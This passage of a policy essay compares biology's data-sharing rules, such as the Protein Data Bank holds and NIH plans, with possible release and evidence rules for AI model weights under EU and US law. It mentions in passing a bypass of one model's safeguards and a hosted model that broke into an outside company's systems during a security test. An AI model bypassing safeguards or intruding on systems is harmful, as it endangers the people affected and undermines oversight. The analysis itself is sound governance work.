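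The NIH's 2014 and 2023 policies bind grant holders, and both still apply. The 2014 policy added requirements on patients' consent and placed much human data in controlled-access databases. The 2023 policy replaced a 2003 rule that applied only to grants of at least $500,000 a year. Every applicant who expects to produce scientific data must now submit a plan for sharing them, and the approved plan becomes a term of the grant. Researchers can limit sharing if they give legal, ethical or technical reasons. If they break the plan, the NIH can take that into account when they next apply for funding.

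As the rules spread to more laboratories, the deadlines grew longer. Genome centres were funded to produce data for others, so they lost little by giving them away. But a small research group depends on publishing papers, and it can lose a discovery to another group if it releases its data before publication. By 2023 the NIH asked nearly all laboratories to share data, though it asked much less of each than it had in 1996.

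### Where public money could work the same way in AI

Funders could demand release before publication because they were paying for the work, and they could enforce the demand because a few large centres did most of the sequencing. By 1999 five centres dominated human sequencing, so an official could check compliance by looking at a handful of websites.

A few AI models come from projects that meet both conditions. Researchers at two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in 2025, and an international group trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer in 2022. Public bodies supplied most of the computing for both models, and each was trained on a single machine. A funder could easily have imposed a rule like the one from Bermuda, but both teams published their weights without one. BLOOM's engineers also kept a public log during training.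 This was similar to nightly release and useful for the same reason, since other teams could learn from faults without paying to repeat them.

A written condition would matter more if a public model became commercially valuable or had a corporate sponsor. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia together committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, to build open models. Open release is the purpose of that project, but another sponsor might well ask for a few months' head start, as the German companies did. A funder could refuse much more easily before signing the grant than afterwards.

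Shared public computing meets the first condition more clearly than the second. The National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States and the European Union's network of supercomputers give researchers machine time they could not otherwise afford, so the provider can set terms. The European Commission did this in 2024, when its Large AI Grand Challenge awarded four small companies time on public supercomputers and expected them either to release their models for non-commercial use or to publish their findings. But most users of shared machines are small groups with short projects, much like ordinary NIH grant holders. A plan agreed at the start, with release by publication or when the allocation ends, as in the 2023 policy, would suit them better than the terms of 1996.

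Daily release would be a poor precedent for AI model weights, at least for capable systems. Errors in an unfinished DNA sequence could mislead its users, but an unfinished AI model may already be able to do harmful things before its developers have trained it to refuse. A public funder would therefore do better to ask for logs and test results during training and decide whether to release the weights at the end.

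The companies that build frontier models are few, and an official could watch them as easily as Collins watched the genome centres. But they pay for training with private money and can turn down a grant that comes with conditions. They also have little need for one another's models, whereas each genome centre needed the sequence that the others produced. Once a sequence was in GenBank, a company could no longer patent it as a new discovery. A company whose rival publishes its weights can still keep its own model secret, though it may have to lower its prices.

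## Who could enforce a release rule on AI developers

A sharing rule works only if someone else controls something the producers need. Crystallographers needed journal editors to accept their papers, and the genome centres needed their next grant. A company that trains a frontier model with its own money needs neither, and it can announce the model on its website and sell access the same day.

*Disseminating biological AI models* (Gitter, 2025), a talk at the US National Academies, contrasted "publisher driven" release with "developer driven" release, in which AI developers decide how, when and where to release their work. Gitter listed places where they might put model weights: Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, research archives, Google Drive, a developer's own website, and torrents, which pass files directly between users' computers. The talk was about models for biology,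 whose developers often publish in journals. Companies that build general-purpose models have even less need for a journal to release their work.

Governments control some other checkpoints, and so do the firms that host models.

| Checkpoint | Whom it reaches | What it can require | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | Documents, testing, changes, withdrawal from the market | Copies that users have already downloaded |
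| US early-access framework, backed by export controls | US developers of hosted models | Government access before release and, in practice, delay | Open-weight models, apparently, and foreign developers |
| Government purchasing | Companies that want government customers | Any term the buyer writes into the contract | Private and foreign customers |
| Download sites and cloud companies | Anyone who relies on them to share or run a model | Removal of the model | Copies elsewhere, and models small enough to run at home |
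| Export controls on weights | Holders of unpublished weights in the US | A licence before the weights go abroad | Published weights and misuse at home |

### The EU's powers over models on its market

The European Commission has the firmest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, these powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

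*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes an escalating series of powers. The AI Office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on the model. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alarm, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can make the company reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

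The Commission's power to demand documents is the closest thing in AI to a rule requiring scientists to deposit their data, though the company gives its records to a regulator, not to the public. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, as The Next Web points out, so it need not first prove that the model breaks the rules.

The Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, though they must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks fail. A company could publish a model's weights during a dialogue. If the Commission then ordered a recall, the company could take down its own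 copy but not copies held by others. The office is also understaffed, and Christoph cites a recommendation that its staff for supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 by 2030.

One less noticed provision might suit staged release. When the office raises a concern about a serious risk, the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. For example, a developer could promise to host a model for six months before publishing the weights. The Commission could then enforce that release date without having to set one waiting period for every model.

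### Early access and export controls in the United States

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Public release might come even later. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order also states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises compulsory licensing.

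Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted access to two models without a licensing law. It told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. The company understood that the government had acted because of a method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that other public models could find the same software flaws without a bypass.

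On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. By 1 July it had lifted the controls on both models, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Other developers had noticed the controls by then. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The voluntary framework has no penalty of its own, but developers now know that Commerce might impose export controls if they refuse to cooperate.

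The legal basis for the June action is weak. Export law covers sending controlled goods, software or technology to foreigners, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions in which Commerce had treated remote use of software as outside that law. Congress was also considering a bill to add remote access, which would hardly be necessary if Commerce already had the power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that users of a hosted model receive answers but never see the weights or the code. Commerce might reply that rivals can train their own models on enough of those answers, a practice known as distillation. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the US the machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code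 from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

At least one AI developer might support a firmer basis in law. Anthropic wrote in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process set out in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The current framework falls well short of that. The administration reportedly completed it in early August without publishing it, and in October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. By contrast, authors could read the crystallographers' one-page policy before they had to follow it.

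MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the framework apparently leaves out models with open weights. If so, it covers only releases that a developer can reverse. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of that model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which would escape the review under such an exemption. Some developers might publish weights to avoid the review.

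### What government customers can ask for

A government has much more freedom to set rules when it is the buyer. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, observes that every restriction Congress has passed on Chinese open-weight models works through the government's own purchases. For example, one defence budget bill gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Sharma doubts that a general ban on downloading would be lawful.

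Purchasing is the only one of these checkpoints that can also encourage release. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government promise in advance to pay for American open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety, with payment only on delivery. This is close to a grant condition, and it would appeal most to companies that struggle to raise money because they give their weights away.

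Paying a leading developer to release its best model would also be expensive. Hedlin puts the necessary commitment at tens of billions of dollars. The genome centres' funders already paid for most of the work, whereas a government would have to offer the developer more than it expects to earn by keeping the model to itself. If a developer already sells to government, a modest condition, such as handing over safety test results, would be far cheaper to obtain. But a purchasing rule does little to restrain developers, since a company can give up the contract and release the model to everybody else.

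### Download sites and cloud companies

Most people who use an open-weight model get it from a public site such as Hugging Face or run it on computers rented from a cloud company. MacCarthy argues that a US ban on dangerous models could therefore work through these firms. The usual objection, which he quotes from the journalist Tony Peng, is that copies spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop honest American users but not criminals abroad. MacCarthy accepts that offshore copies are a real gap, but he still expects a ban to drive such models underground, where ordinary businesses would not look for them.

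Both are partly right, depending on the size of the model. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Someone who downloads one from a torrent still needs somewhere to run it, and a cloud company can refuse. Moonshot itself relies on large hosts being few enough to find. According to Sharma, its licence for Kimi K3 requires big hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. But no cloud company can stop someone from using a model small enough to run on a personal computer.

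A platform rule would also have to define what counts as the banned model. The Atlantic Council asked in July 2026 how a ban on Chinese models would treat an American company that runs one on its own servers, a version that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Anyone can alter open weights, so a rule that identified a model by its exact file would be easy to evade, while a rule that covered every derivative would also ban many harmless products.

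Download sites might be more useful for checking whether developers follow a release rule than for banning models. A site could decline to list a large model until the developer supplied a record of its safety tests, much as journals came to ask for an accession number. Developers could still post the weights elsewhere, as authors could once choose a more lenient journal, but most users would not look there.

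### Export controls on the weights themselves

Export law is easier to apply to a file of weights than to a hosted service, since whoever receives the file has the technology. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and did not control open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule.

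Leaving out open weights was consistent with the rest of export law, which generally exempts software that its owner has already distributed widely. The exemption protects free access to information, but it also lets a developer put an AI model beyond the controls by publishing it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of these models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they are published. To control the weights themselves, the government would have to act before publication.

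A licence requirement at that stage would practically end open release. Writers at Just Security point out that developers would have to check the identity of anyone who wanted a copy, and that the controls would do little about misuse by people inside the country. American developers might also challenge the requirement in court as a restriction on speech. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. That would be prudent, since a court could otherwise strike down the whole scheme while developers were publishing the models it covered.

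### A biological rule with the same gap

The US government now faces a similar enforcement problem in biology. Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could try to buy pieces of a dangerous virus. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must check every order of 50 or more chemical units against a list of dangerous sequences, verify the customer's identity and report suspicious orders. The policy also requires machines that print DNA inside a laboratory to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised.

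Federally funded researchers who violate the new U.S. DNA screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, can lose their current funding and their eligibility for more for up to five years. A violation can also count against their whole institution. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy DNA from any supplier.

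The policy will lead to some screening of other customers' orders too, because a supplier with both federal and private business may find it simplest to screen every order. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip it, as the policy's preamble acknowledges. Major American DNA makers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole US market, and bills in both houses of Congress could create one.

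The gap matters more for DNA synthesis than it did for protein structures. A company that declined to publish a structure deprived other scientists of one entry, but a person planning an attack can buy DNA from a supplier that does not screen orders. An AI rule tied to grants or government contracts would have the same weakness. Careful companies might adopt its standard for all their customers, as may happen with the DNA policy, but the rule would miss the developers least inclined to be careful.

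### Why rules of restraint are harder to enforce

Data-sharing mandates in biology required researchers to disclose data they might otherwise have withheld. Most proposals for AI would instead require developers to delay a model's release or release less of it. This difference changes who has a motive to break the rule and how much damage a single breach does.

Under a deposition mandate, a laboratory could gain a lead over its rivals by withholding its data. Nearly everyone else wanted the data and had a reason to complain if they were missing. Wlodawer's letters to editors got some missing coordinates deposited, and a late deposit was almost as useful as a prompt one. But if a developer publishes weights too early, a complaint achieves very little, and customers who want the model have little reason to make one. Any employee, partner or thief with a copy can also publish the weights.

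Partial compliance is also much less useful under a rule that restricts release than under one that requires sharing. The Protein Data Bank was already valuable in 1980, when it held about seven in ten published structures. If seven in ten AI developers withheld their weights but another published an equivalent model, users could download that one, and the rule would achieve little beyond a short delay. A rule against release therefore needs to bind nearly every developer capable of building the model. This is more feasible while the model is at the frontier and only a few developers can build it than six months later, when more can.

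Different AI companies would also resist different rules. A company that sells only hosted access would lose little from a ban on publishing weights, and might gain if its free competitors disappeared. Companies that profit from open models have reason to oppose such a ban. Sharma reports that Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud business, and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. A rule that delays hosted release would hurt the leading developer most, because it would forgo income while the others caught up. Someone drafting a rule should expect companies to present their commercial interests as concern for safety or openness, and check which companies would profit from the rule.

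Some of the powers over AI developers do force disclosure, though only to officials. A company might prefer not to give the EU the documents it demands or the US government early access. Biology's experience applies more directly to these powers, but its archive was public, so any reader could see that a structure was missing. Outsiders cannot see what is missing from a confidential file, so the officials who receive it need the staff and expertise to notice.

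### Developers in other countries

A journal's data-sharing rule applied to every author who wanted to publish there, in any country, while a government's rule applies only within its territory or to companies that want something from it. The strongest open-weight models now come from China, where neither the US nor the EU can stop a company from releasing one.

The Chinese government could enforce a release rule on its developers. Webster has no doubt that it can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and infers that it has not yet considered the risk unacceptable. Open release has brought Chinese developers attention, investors and foreign users. It also suits companies short of advanced chips, because other people can supply the computers to run their models. American chip export controls have therefore probably given Chinese developers another reason to publish their weights.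 The policy may change. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of the country's best models.

When only one country restricts its models, some users switch to another country's. A group of US senators wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that the administration's unpredictable handling of American models gave companies more reason to adopt Chinese ones. Fewer customers switch if the delay is short and its terms are known in advance, since they can plan to wait. If a model they already use is suddenly ordered switched off, they learn to keep a downloaded alternative.

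A government can best influence a foreign developer by controlling its access to customers. The EU already does this, and MacCarthy wants the United States to make safety requirements a condition of selling any model there, open or closed, foreign or domestic. This would matter to Moonshot, whose income from hosted access reportedly tripled after it released Kimi K3. The leaders of the Human Genome Project had similar influence over Germany, whose sequencing groups wanted to remain in the project. But a German laboratory could not have produced the whole genome alone, whereas a developer shut out of a market can still put its weights online for anyone there to download.

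## Choosing what must be handed over and checking it

A regulator with the power to enforce a sharing rule still has to decide what developers must share. In biology, rules that required researchers to deposit a particular file in a particular database worked much better than general requirements to share data. But even the Protein Data Bank accepted structures for decades that nobody could fully check, because it did not require the experimental data behind them.

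### What authors owed under the 1989 policy

Under the crystallographers' 1989 policy, how much authors had to deposit depended on what their paper claimed. If it described only the path of the protein chain, they could deposit the position of one particular backbone carbon atom for each amino acid. If their interpretation depended on atomic details, they had to deposit the full atomic coordinates. The IUCr's text applied this requirement to any paper that included a figure showing the side groups that branch off the chain, or a number calculated from the coordinates. An editor could therefore tell from the paper what its authors had to deposit, without knowing what else they had in their files.

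A separate clause required authors to deposit structure factors, the processed X-ray measurements, down to the finest level of detail reported in the paper. This prevented them from reporting a detailed picture while depositing only enough data for a coarser one. The policy encouraged, but did not require, them to deposit the extra measurements that had helped them turn the scattering pattern into a picture.

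The exemption for papers purely about methods followed the same logic. A crystallographer who demonstrated a new technique on an unpublished protein was making no claim about the protein, so could keep its structure private. But readers then could not rerun the technique on the data offered as evidence that it worked.

Under the policy, authors "should" deposit both coordinates and structure factors. In practice the structure factors were optional, as Berman and colleagues describe them. RCSB PDB (2008) counted 40,855 X-ray structures in the archive on 1 January 2008 but only 30,057 files of structure factors, so about a quarter of the structures still lacked this evidence nearly two decades after the policy.

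### Why coordinates were not enough

Atomic coordinates are an interpretation of the measurements. A crystallographer uses the measurements to calculate a map of the electrons in the crystal, fits atoms into it and adjusts them until the fit is good. Someone with only the coordinates can check whether the result looks like a protein, for example whether the bonds have normal lengths and no two atoms overlap. These checks catch some bad errors, but the fitting programs already push bonds towards their normal lengths. *A New Generation of Crystallographic Validation Tools for the Protein Data Bank* (Read, Adams and colleagues, 2011) points out that this partly hides mistakes.

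To find out whether the atoms match the experiment, a reader needs the structure factors. The usual measure of the mismatch is the R value:

R = Σ |F<sub>obs</sub> − F<sub>calc</sub>| / Σ F<sub>obs</sub>

Here F<sub>obs</sub> is the measured strength of each scattered ray, F<sub>calc</sub> is the strength that the coordinates predict, and R is zero when the two match perfectly. A crystallographer can lower R by adjusting the atoms until they fit the noise in the data. In 1992 Axel Brünger introduced the free R value to guard against this. The crystallographer sets aside a small share of the measurements, fits the atoms to the rest, and calculates R only on the share set aside.

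The International Union of Crystallography recommended compulsory deposition of structure factors in 2000 and enforced it in its own journals. The rest of the field followed after a fraud case. In 2006 *Nature* published three models of the same human immune protein, C3b, from different laboratories. One differed from the other two and had physically unlikely features. About a dozen structures from the same senior scientist came under suspicion, and the US Office of Research Integrity later confirmed the fraud. Kleywegt, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *Community recommendations on cryoEM data archiving and validation*, say that this case led directly to the compulsory deposition of structure factors.

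wwPDB's *2007 News* (2007), from the international partnership that runs the archive, announced that the requirement would start on 1 February 2008. It was a condition of deposition itself, so the archive could now do much of the enforcing. An author without structure factors could not complete a deposit, and journals wanted proof of one.

The partnership also convened a task force, led by Randy Read, to decide what to check once the evidence was available. The task force tested possible checks on the whole archive, which then held about 70,000 structures. Read and colleagues recommended showing each score as a percentile relative to the whole archive and to structures with a similar level of detail, so that a biologist could interpret it without knowing the technical targets. They also wanted referees and editors to see a short summary before publication. The archive has produced such reports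 for new X-ray structures since 2013. wwPDB's *Instructions to Journals* now recommends that journals require authors to submit the full report with their manuscript.

*The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* reports that the task force's methods could pick out the structures suspected of being fabricated, though experts already knew about these cases. A forger can also invent measurements. *Distortions, deviations and alternative facts* describes a large fraud in small-molecule crystallography, in which the culprits took genuine structures and swapped one metal atom for another. In the most blatant cases they used the same set of measurements for more than one compound, which made the fraud easier to prove. Requiring evidence makes forgery harder and leaves a record that others can examine later.

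Structural biologists have since applied the lesson to electron microscopy, in which they combine many images of frozen molecules into a three-dimensional map. Kleywegt and colleagues recommend requiring authors to deposit two "half-maps", each calculated from half of the images, because many checks work by comparing them. They also want authors to deposit every map that appears in a figure. They would encourage, but not require, authors to deposit the underlying particle images, although these would allow better checks. Few authors deposit raw images voluntarily. Berman and colleagues reported in 2020 that about 4% of the maps deposited since 2012 had accompanying raw images. A rule should therefore require at least the data needed for the standard checks.

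### The principle that evidence follows the claim

The US National Research Council's *Sharing Publication-Related Data and Materials* (2003) extended this approach to all the life sciences. It described publication as an exchange in which scientists receive credit for disclosing their findings. Authors therefore owe readers whatever is "central or integral" to the paper, meaning what a skilled person would need to verify its main claims, and must supply it in a form that others can build on. The obligation is the same for companies and universities.

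The committee worked out what this meant using imaginary papers about the kangaroo. Authors who announce its complete genome must release the whole sequence. If they report only 57 new proteins of a certain type, they need to release only those 57 sequences, even if they sequenced the whole genome to find them. But if they claim to have found every protein of that type, they must release the whole genome, because otherwise nobody could check that the list is complete.

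The National Research Council applies the same principle to software. If a paper's finding is a new algorithm, its authors must describe it fully or release the source code. If they announce a program for biologists to use, they must supply at least a working copy. They need not share a private search tool if a standard one would have given the same results. By this standard, *Nature* was arguably wrong to publish the protein predictor AlphaFold 3 without its code in 2024.

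Editors and referees decide the doubtful cases. This works reasonably well in science because authors who claim less also receive less credit. It would work less well for AI, since a company can earn money from a model while claiming very little about it.

### How authors respond to different rules

*Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data* is the clearest comparison of different rules. Vines, Andrew and colleagues (2013) looked for one kind of genetic data behind 229 papers in 12 journals. Where journals only recommended archiving, 10 of 89 datasets were online, which was not significantly better than at journals with no policy. Compared with having no policy, a compulsory rule raised the odds of finding the data 17-fold, or 974-fold if the journal also made authors state in the paper where the data were.

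The last figure should be read with some caution. Odds compare the chance of finding the data with the chance of not finding them, so they grow very fast as compliance approaches 100%. Only two journals had this kind of rule, the margin of error runs from about 98 to 9,700, and Vines worked in the editorial office of one of them. Still, the overall effect is convincing. Three of the journals with compulsory rules had published 27 comparable papers in 2010, before their rules began, and none of those papers had archived data. A longer recommendation did not help much. *PLOS ONE* had one of more than 1,000 words and 11% of its data online, against 7% for a journal with a simple request.

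Many authors offer to send data on request instead. Vines and colleagues emailed requests for the data behind 57 papers and obtained about 59% of the datasets, after about a week on average. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak had far less success in a later study, *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*. They requested data for 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share it, and received it for only 122, or 6.8%. The papers came from a wide range of biomedical journals, and patient privacy may explain some refusals, but most authors did not reply.

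A statement about data helps only if an editor can check it. An editor can use an accession number to confirm before publication that a deposit exists, but nobody can test a promise to share until a reader asks for the data. In *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, researchers obtained the data from 2 of 65 trials published before medical journals began to require a sharing statement, and from 2 of 65 published afterwards. About 90% of the scientists surveyed in *Codifying Collegiality* said they always deposited data when a journal required it, but such self-reports are no substitute for checking.

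Broad rules let authors choose the easiest way to comply. In 2014 the publisher PLOS began to require authors to share "all data underlying the findings" and state where to find them (*Data Access for the Open Access Literature*). *Data sharing in PLOS ONE* (Federer, Belter and colleagues, 2018) examined 47,593 papers published under the policy. Only about 20% of the statements pointed to a public database, PLOS's preferred option. More often, authors said the data were in the paper or its supplement, and it was unclear whether those data met the policy's requirements. *Publishers, funders and institutions* (Montague-Hellen, 2023), a study of 3,277 British articles, found the best practice among authors whose publishers and funders said clearly which data to share and where.

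Even data deposited in the right place may be of little use. *Public Data Archiving in Ecology and Evolution* (Roche, Kruuk and colleagues, 2015) examined 100 datasets from journals with strong archiving rules and found that 56% were incomplete and 64% were archived in a way that hindered reuse. The Protein Data Bank avoids many of these problems because it accepts only a few kinds of file, in set formats, and tests them on arrival. *Journal research data policies in materials science* (2026) proposes a less demanding minimum for other fields. Authors would deposit the data behind their main claims in a recognised database, with a permanent identifier and a licence for reuse, and referees would confirm that the files were there.

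### What each part of a model lets outsiders check

A rule requiring AI developers to hand over "the model" would be as vague as one requiring scientists to hand over their data. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into datasets, code and weights, each with several parts. Even "the weights" could mean the weights before or after fine-tuning, a compressed copy, or snapshots saved during training. A hosted product may also add filters and hidden instructions, so tests of the weights would not show exactly what its users encounter.

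*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 100 yes-or-no questions to measure what 13 companies disclosed about their leading models. The table shows some of its counts and what each item would let an outsider check.

| What the developer hands over | What an outsider can check with it | What the 13 companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How a fixed copy behaves in any test, before and after fine-tuning, and how it works inside | 5 published them |
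| Training code | Whether the training method works, at least in a small trial | 1 published it |
| Training data | Whether they included test questions, private records or dangerous material | 5 disclosed the amount |
| Account of the training method | Whether the developer's explanation is plausible | About half described the stages and aims |
| Results of capability tests | Whether the scores are right, if the test prompts and code come with them | 12 published results, 2 with prompts and code |
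| Results of risk tests | Whether the safety claims are right, on the same condition | 4 published results, 1 with prompts and code |

Most developers tell the public how well their models perform, but very few supply enough for anyone to repeat the tests. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. However, 55 of the questions were new and many others were stricter, so the drop does not show how much practice worsened.

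A researcher with a model's published weights can repeat a test but cannot tell whether the questions were in the training data. If they were, the score is misleading for the same reason as an R value calculated on the data used for fitting. Crystallographers' standard remedy is the free R value, which is calculated on data left out of the fitting. But none of the 13 companies disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

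AI researchers have traditionally cared more about sharing methods than models. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 AI researchers, in which 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods and 22% thought the same of the trained model. A general description is useful to other researchers, but it is the hardest item in the table to check because an outsider cannot tell whether the developer followed it.

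### Making test evidence compulsory

A rule could require test evidence from every frontier developer and still let each one keep its weights private. Wan and colleagues' results show that providing evidence and releasing weights are separable. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, scored 72 without publishing its weights, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta published theirs and finished in the bottom half.

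Voluntary reporting has not been reliable. Fourteen companies prepared reports for the 2024 index, but only seven did so in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024, then withheld both figures for its next one. But willing companies do disclose more when asked precise questions. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their weights from theft, and some did so for the first time in response to the index's questions.

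The regulator should list the questions that every developer must answer, such as whether the model can carry out a cyberattack unaided. This would depart from the Academies' principle in one respect, but it is necessary because a company that owed evidence only for its claims could avoid the rule by saying nothing about danger. For each answer, the developer would file the prompts, the scoring code, the model's full responses and the exact version tested, and report any known overlap between the prompts and the training data.

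An archive could then check the file much as the Protein Data Bank does. Software would confirm that nothing was missing and recalculate the scores, and a short report would compare them with those of other models. Staff could repeat a sample of the tests through hosted access if the developer kept the tested version available. Judging whether a disclosure is adequate also seems manageable, since two people who independently scored the index agreed on 89% of 1,300 decisions.

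A 2007 US law required sponsors to report the results of registered clinical trials, but many ignored it and officials did little to enforce it, according to *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research*. Sponsors could carry on without reporting, whereas crystallographers must submit structure factors to complete the deposit that journals expect. An AI rule would work better if developers needed a receipt from the archive before releasing a model.

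Publishing the full file would cause two problems. Test questions that appear online can end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test worthless. Some answers, such as those about weapons, would be dangerous to publish. The archive could release the scores and methods while showing the sensitive questions and answers only to approved testers. Developers might also run many tests and file only the flattering results, so the regulator would need to choose at least some of the tests itself.

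The 1989 policy had two levels of deposit, and the evidence required from AI developers could be tiered in the same way. A developer offering only hosted access could test the product as customers will use it, with its filters in place. One that plans to publish the weights should also file results for a copy without those filters, fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, because some users will make those changes.

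## Setting the delay before release

After deciding what developers must hand over, a regulator has to decide when. Data-sharing rules in biology have used two kinds of delay. Holds keep deposited data out of public view, while use embargoes restrict only what other people may publish from the data.

Biologists argued for years about how long these delays should last, mostly over what was fair to the people who had produced the data. A delay before the release of an AI model is meant to protect people the model might harm. The periods biologists settled on are therefore a poor guide for AI, though some of their methods for starting and ending a delay are worth borrowing.

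### The argument over holds

The International Union of Crystallography's 1989 policy let depositors withhold atomic coordinates for up to one year after publication and structure factors, the underlying measurements, for up to four. A reader might therefore see a structure three years before being able to check it against the measurements.

*Protein Data Bank Deposits* (Sussman 1998) reports that in late 1997 depositors asked for a one-year hold on more than 75% of new entries. Joel Sussman, who ran the archive at the time, wanted that share to fall.

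Supporters of the hold pointed to the cost and risk of solving an important structure. According to *Immediate Release of Crystallographic Data*, *Science* had originally allowed holds for this reason. By the late 1990s, laboratories could solve many proteins much faster, but Baker and Saenger noted that crystallographers had also moved on to harder proteins, which still often took years. They also worried that a sudden change would weaken the habit of depositing data, which had taken a decade to build.

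Opponents replied that readers need the data behind a paper to check it and build on it, and that the public should have the results of research it has paid for. Wlodawer's petition, in the *Open letter*, proposed that depositors choose only between immediate release and release on publication, and that the longest hold on structure factors fall from four years to one. It added that fields such as gene sequencing had never allowed long holds. The union's president wrote in *Changing Times in Macromolecular Crystallography* that crystallographers had always accepted that data should come out with the paper, but that the files for proteins were too large for journals to print.

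In a poll by *Nature Structural Biology*, 33% of respondents opposed ending the hold on coordinates. Baker and Saenger proposed a compromise in which immediate release would be normal, but authors could still request a six-month hold on coordinates and a one-year hold on structure factors.

### Release on publication

*Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* all ran editorials on data release in 1998, and journals began to require release on publication. On 9 July the Protein Data Bank introduced matching procedures, and its updated deposit software let authors choose "release on publication". By December the archive had received 813 entries through that software, and authors had asked for a hold on fewer than 22% of them. Protein Data Bank (1999), the archive's January newsletter, put the share at about 20% and falling.

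Sussman took this as proof of "a profound change in the attitude" of most crystallographers. That is doubtful, since Baker and Saenger found them evenly split in the same autumn. More likely, the rule changed what researchers did before it changed their minds, because many authors who would have liked a hold wanted a paper in a leading journal more, and the software gave them an easy alternative.

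The experimental data behind the structures came out more slowly. In November 1998 the Protein Data Bank had released about 2,000 files of structure factors and was still withholding another 1,300, some for up to four years. Early deposit was still useful. According to the archive's newsletter, one of the most popular uses of the stored files was to recover data that crystallographers had mislaid.

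Baker and Saenger had feared that companies would stop publishing if they lost the hold. The archive's later growth suggests that not many did, and according to the newsletter, companies had begun to deposit some structures without publishing. But nobody can count the structures that companies solved and kept private.

### Use embargoes

Holds did not suit the large genome centres, which had to post sequence long before they had a paper. The Fort Lauderdale agreement of 2003 relied on courtesy to keep outsiders from publishing the first analysis. It asked producers to publish a short description of their project at the start, so that users could cite it and would know which analyses the producers had planned. It set no penalty for users who published first, though editors and referees could object to their papers. The agreement accepted occasional breaches for the sake of early data.

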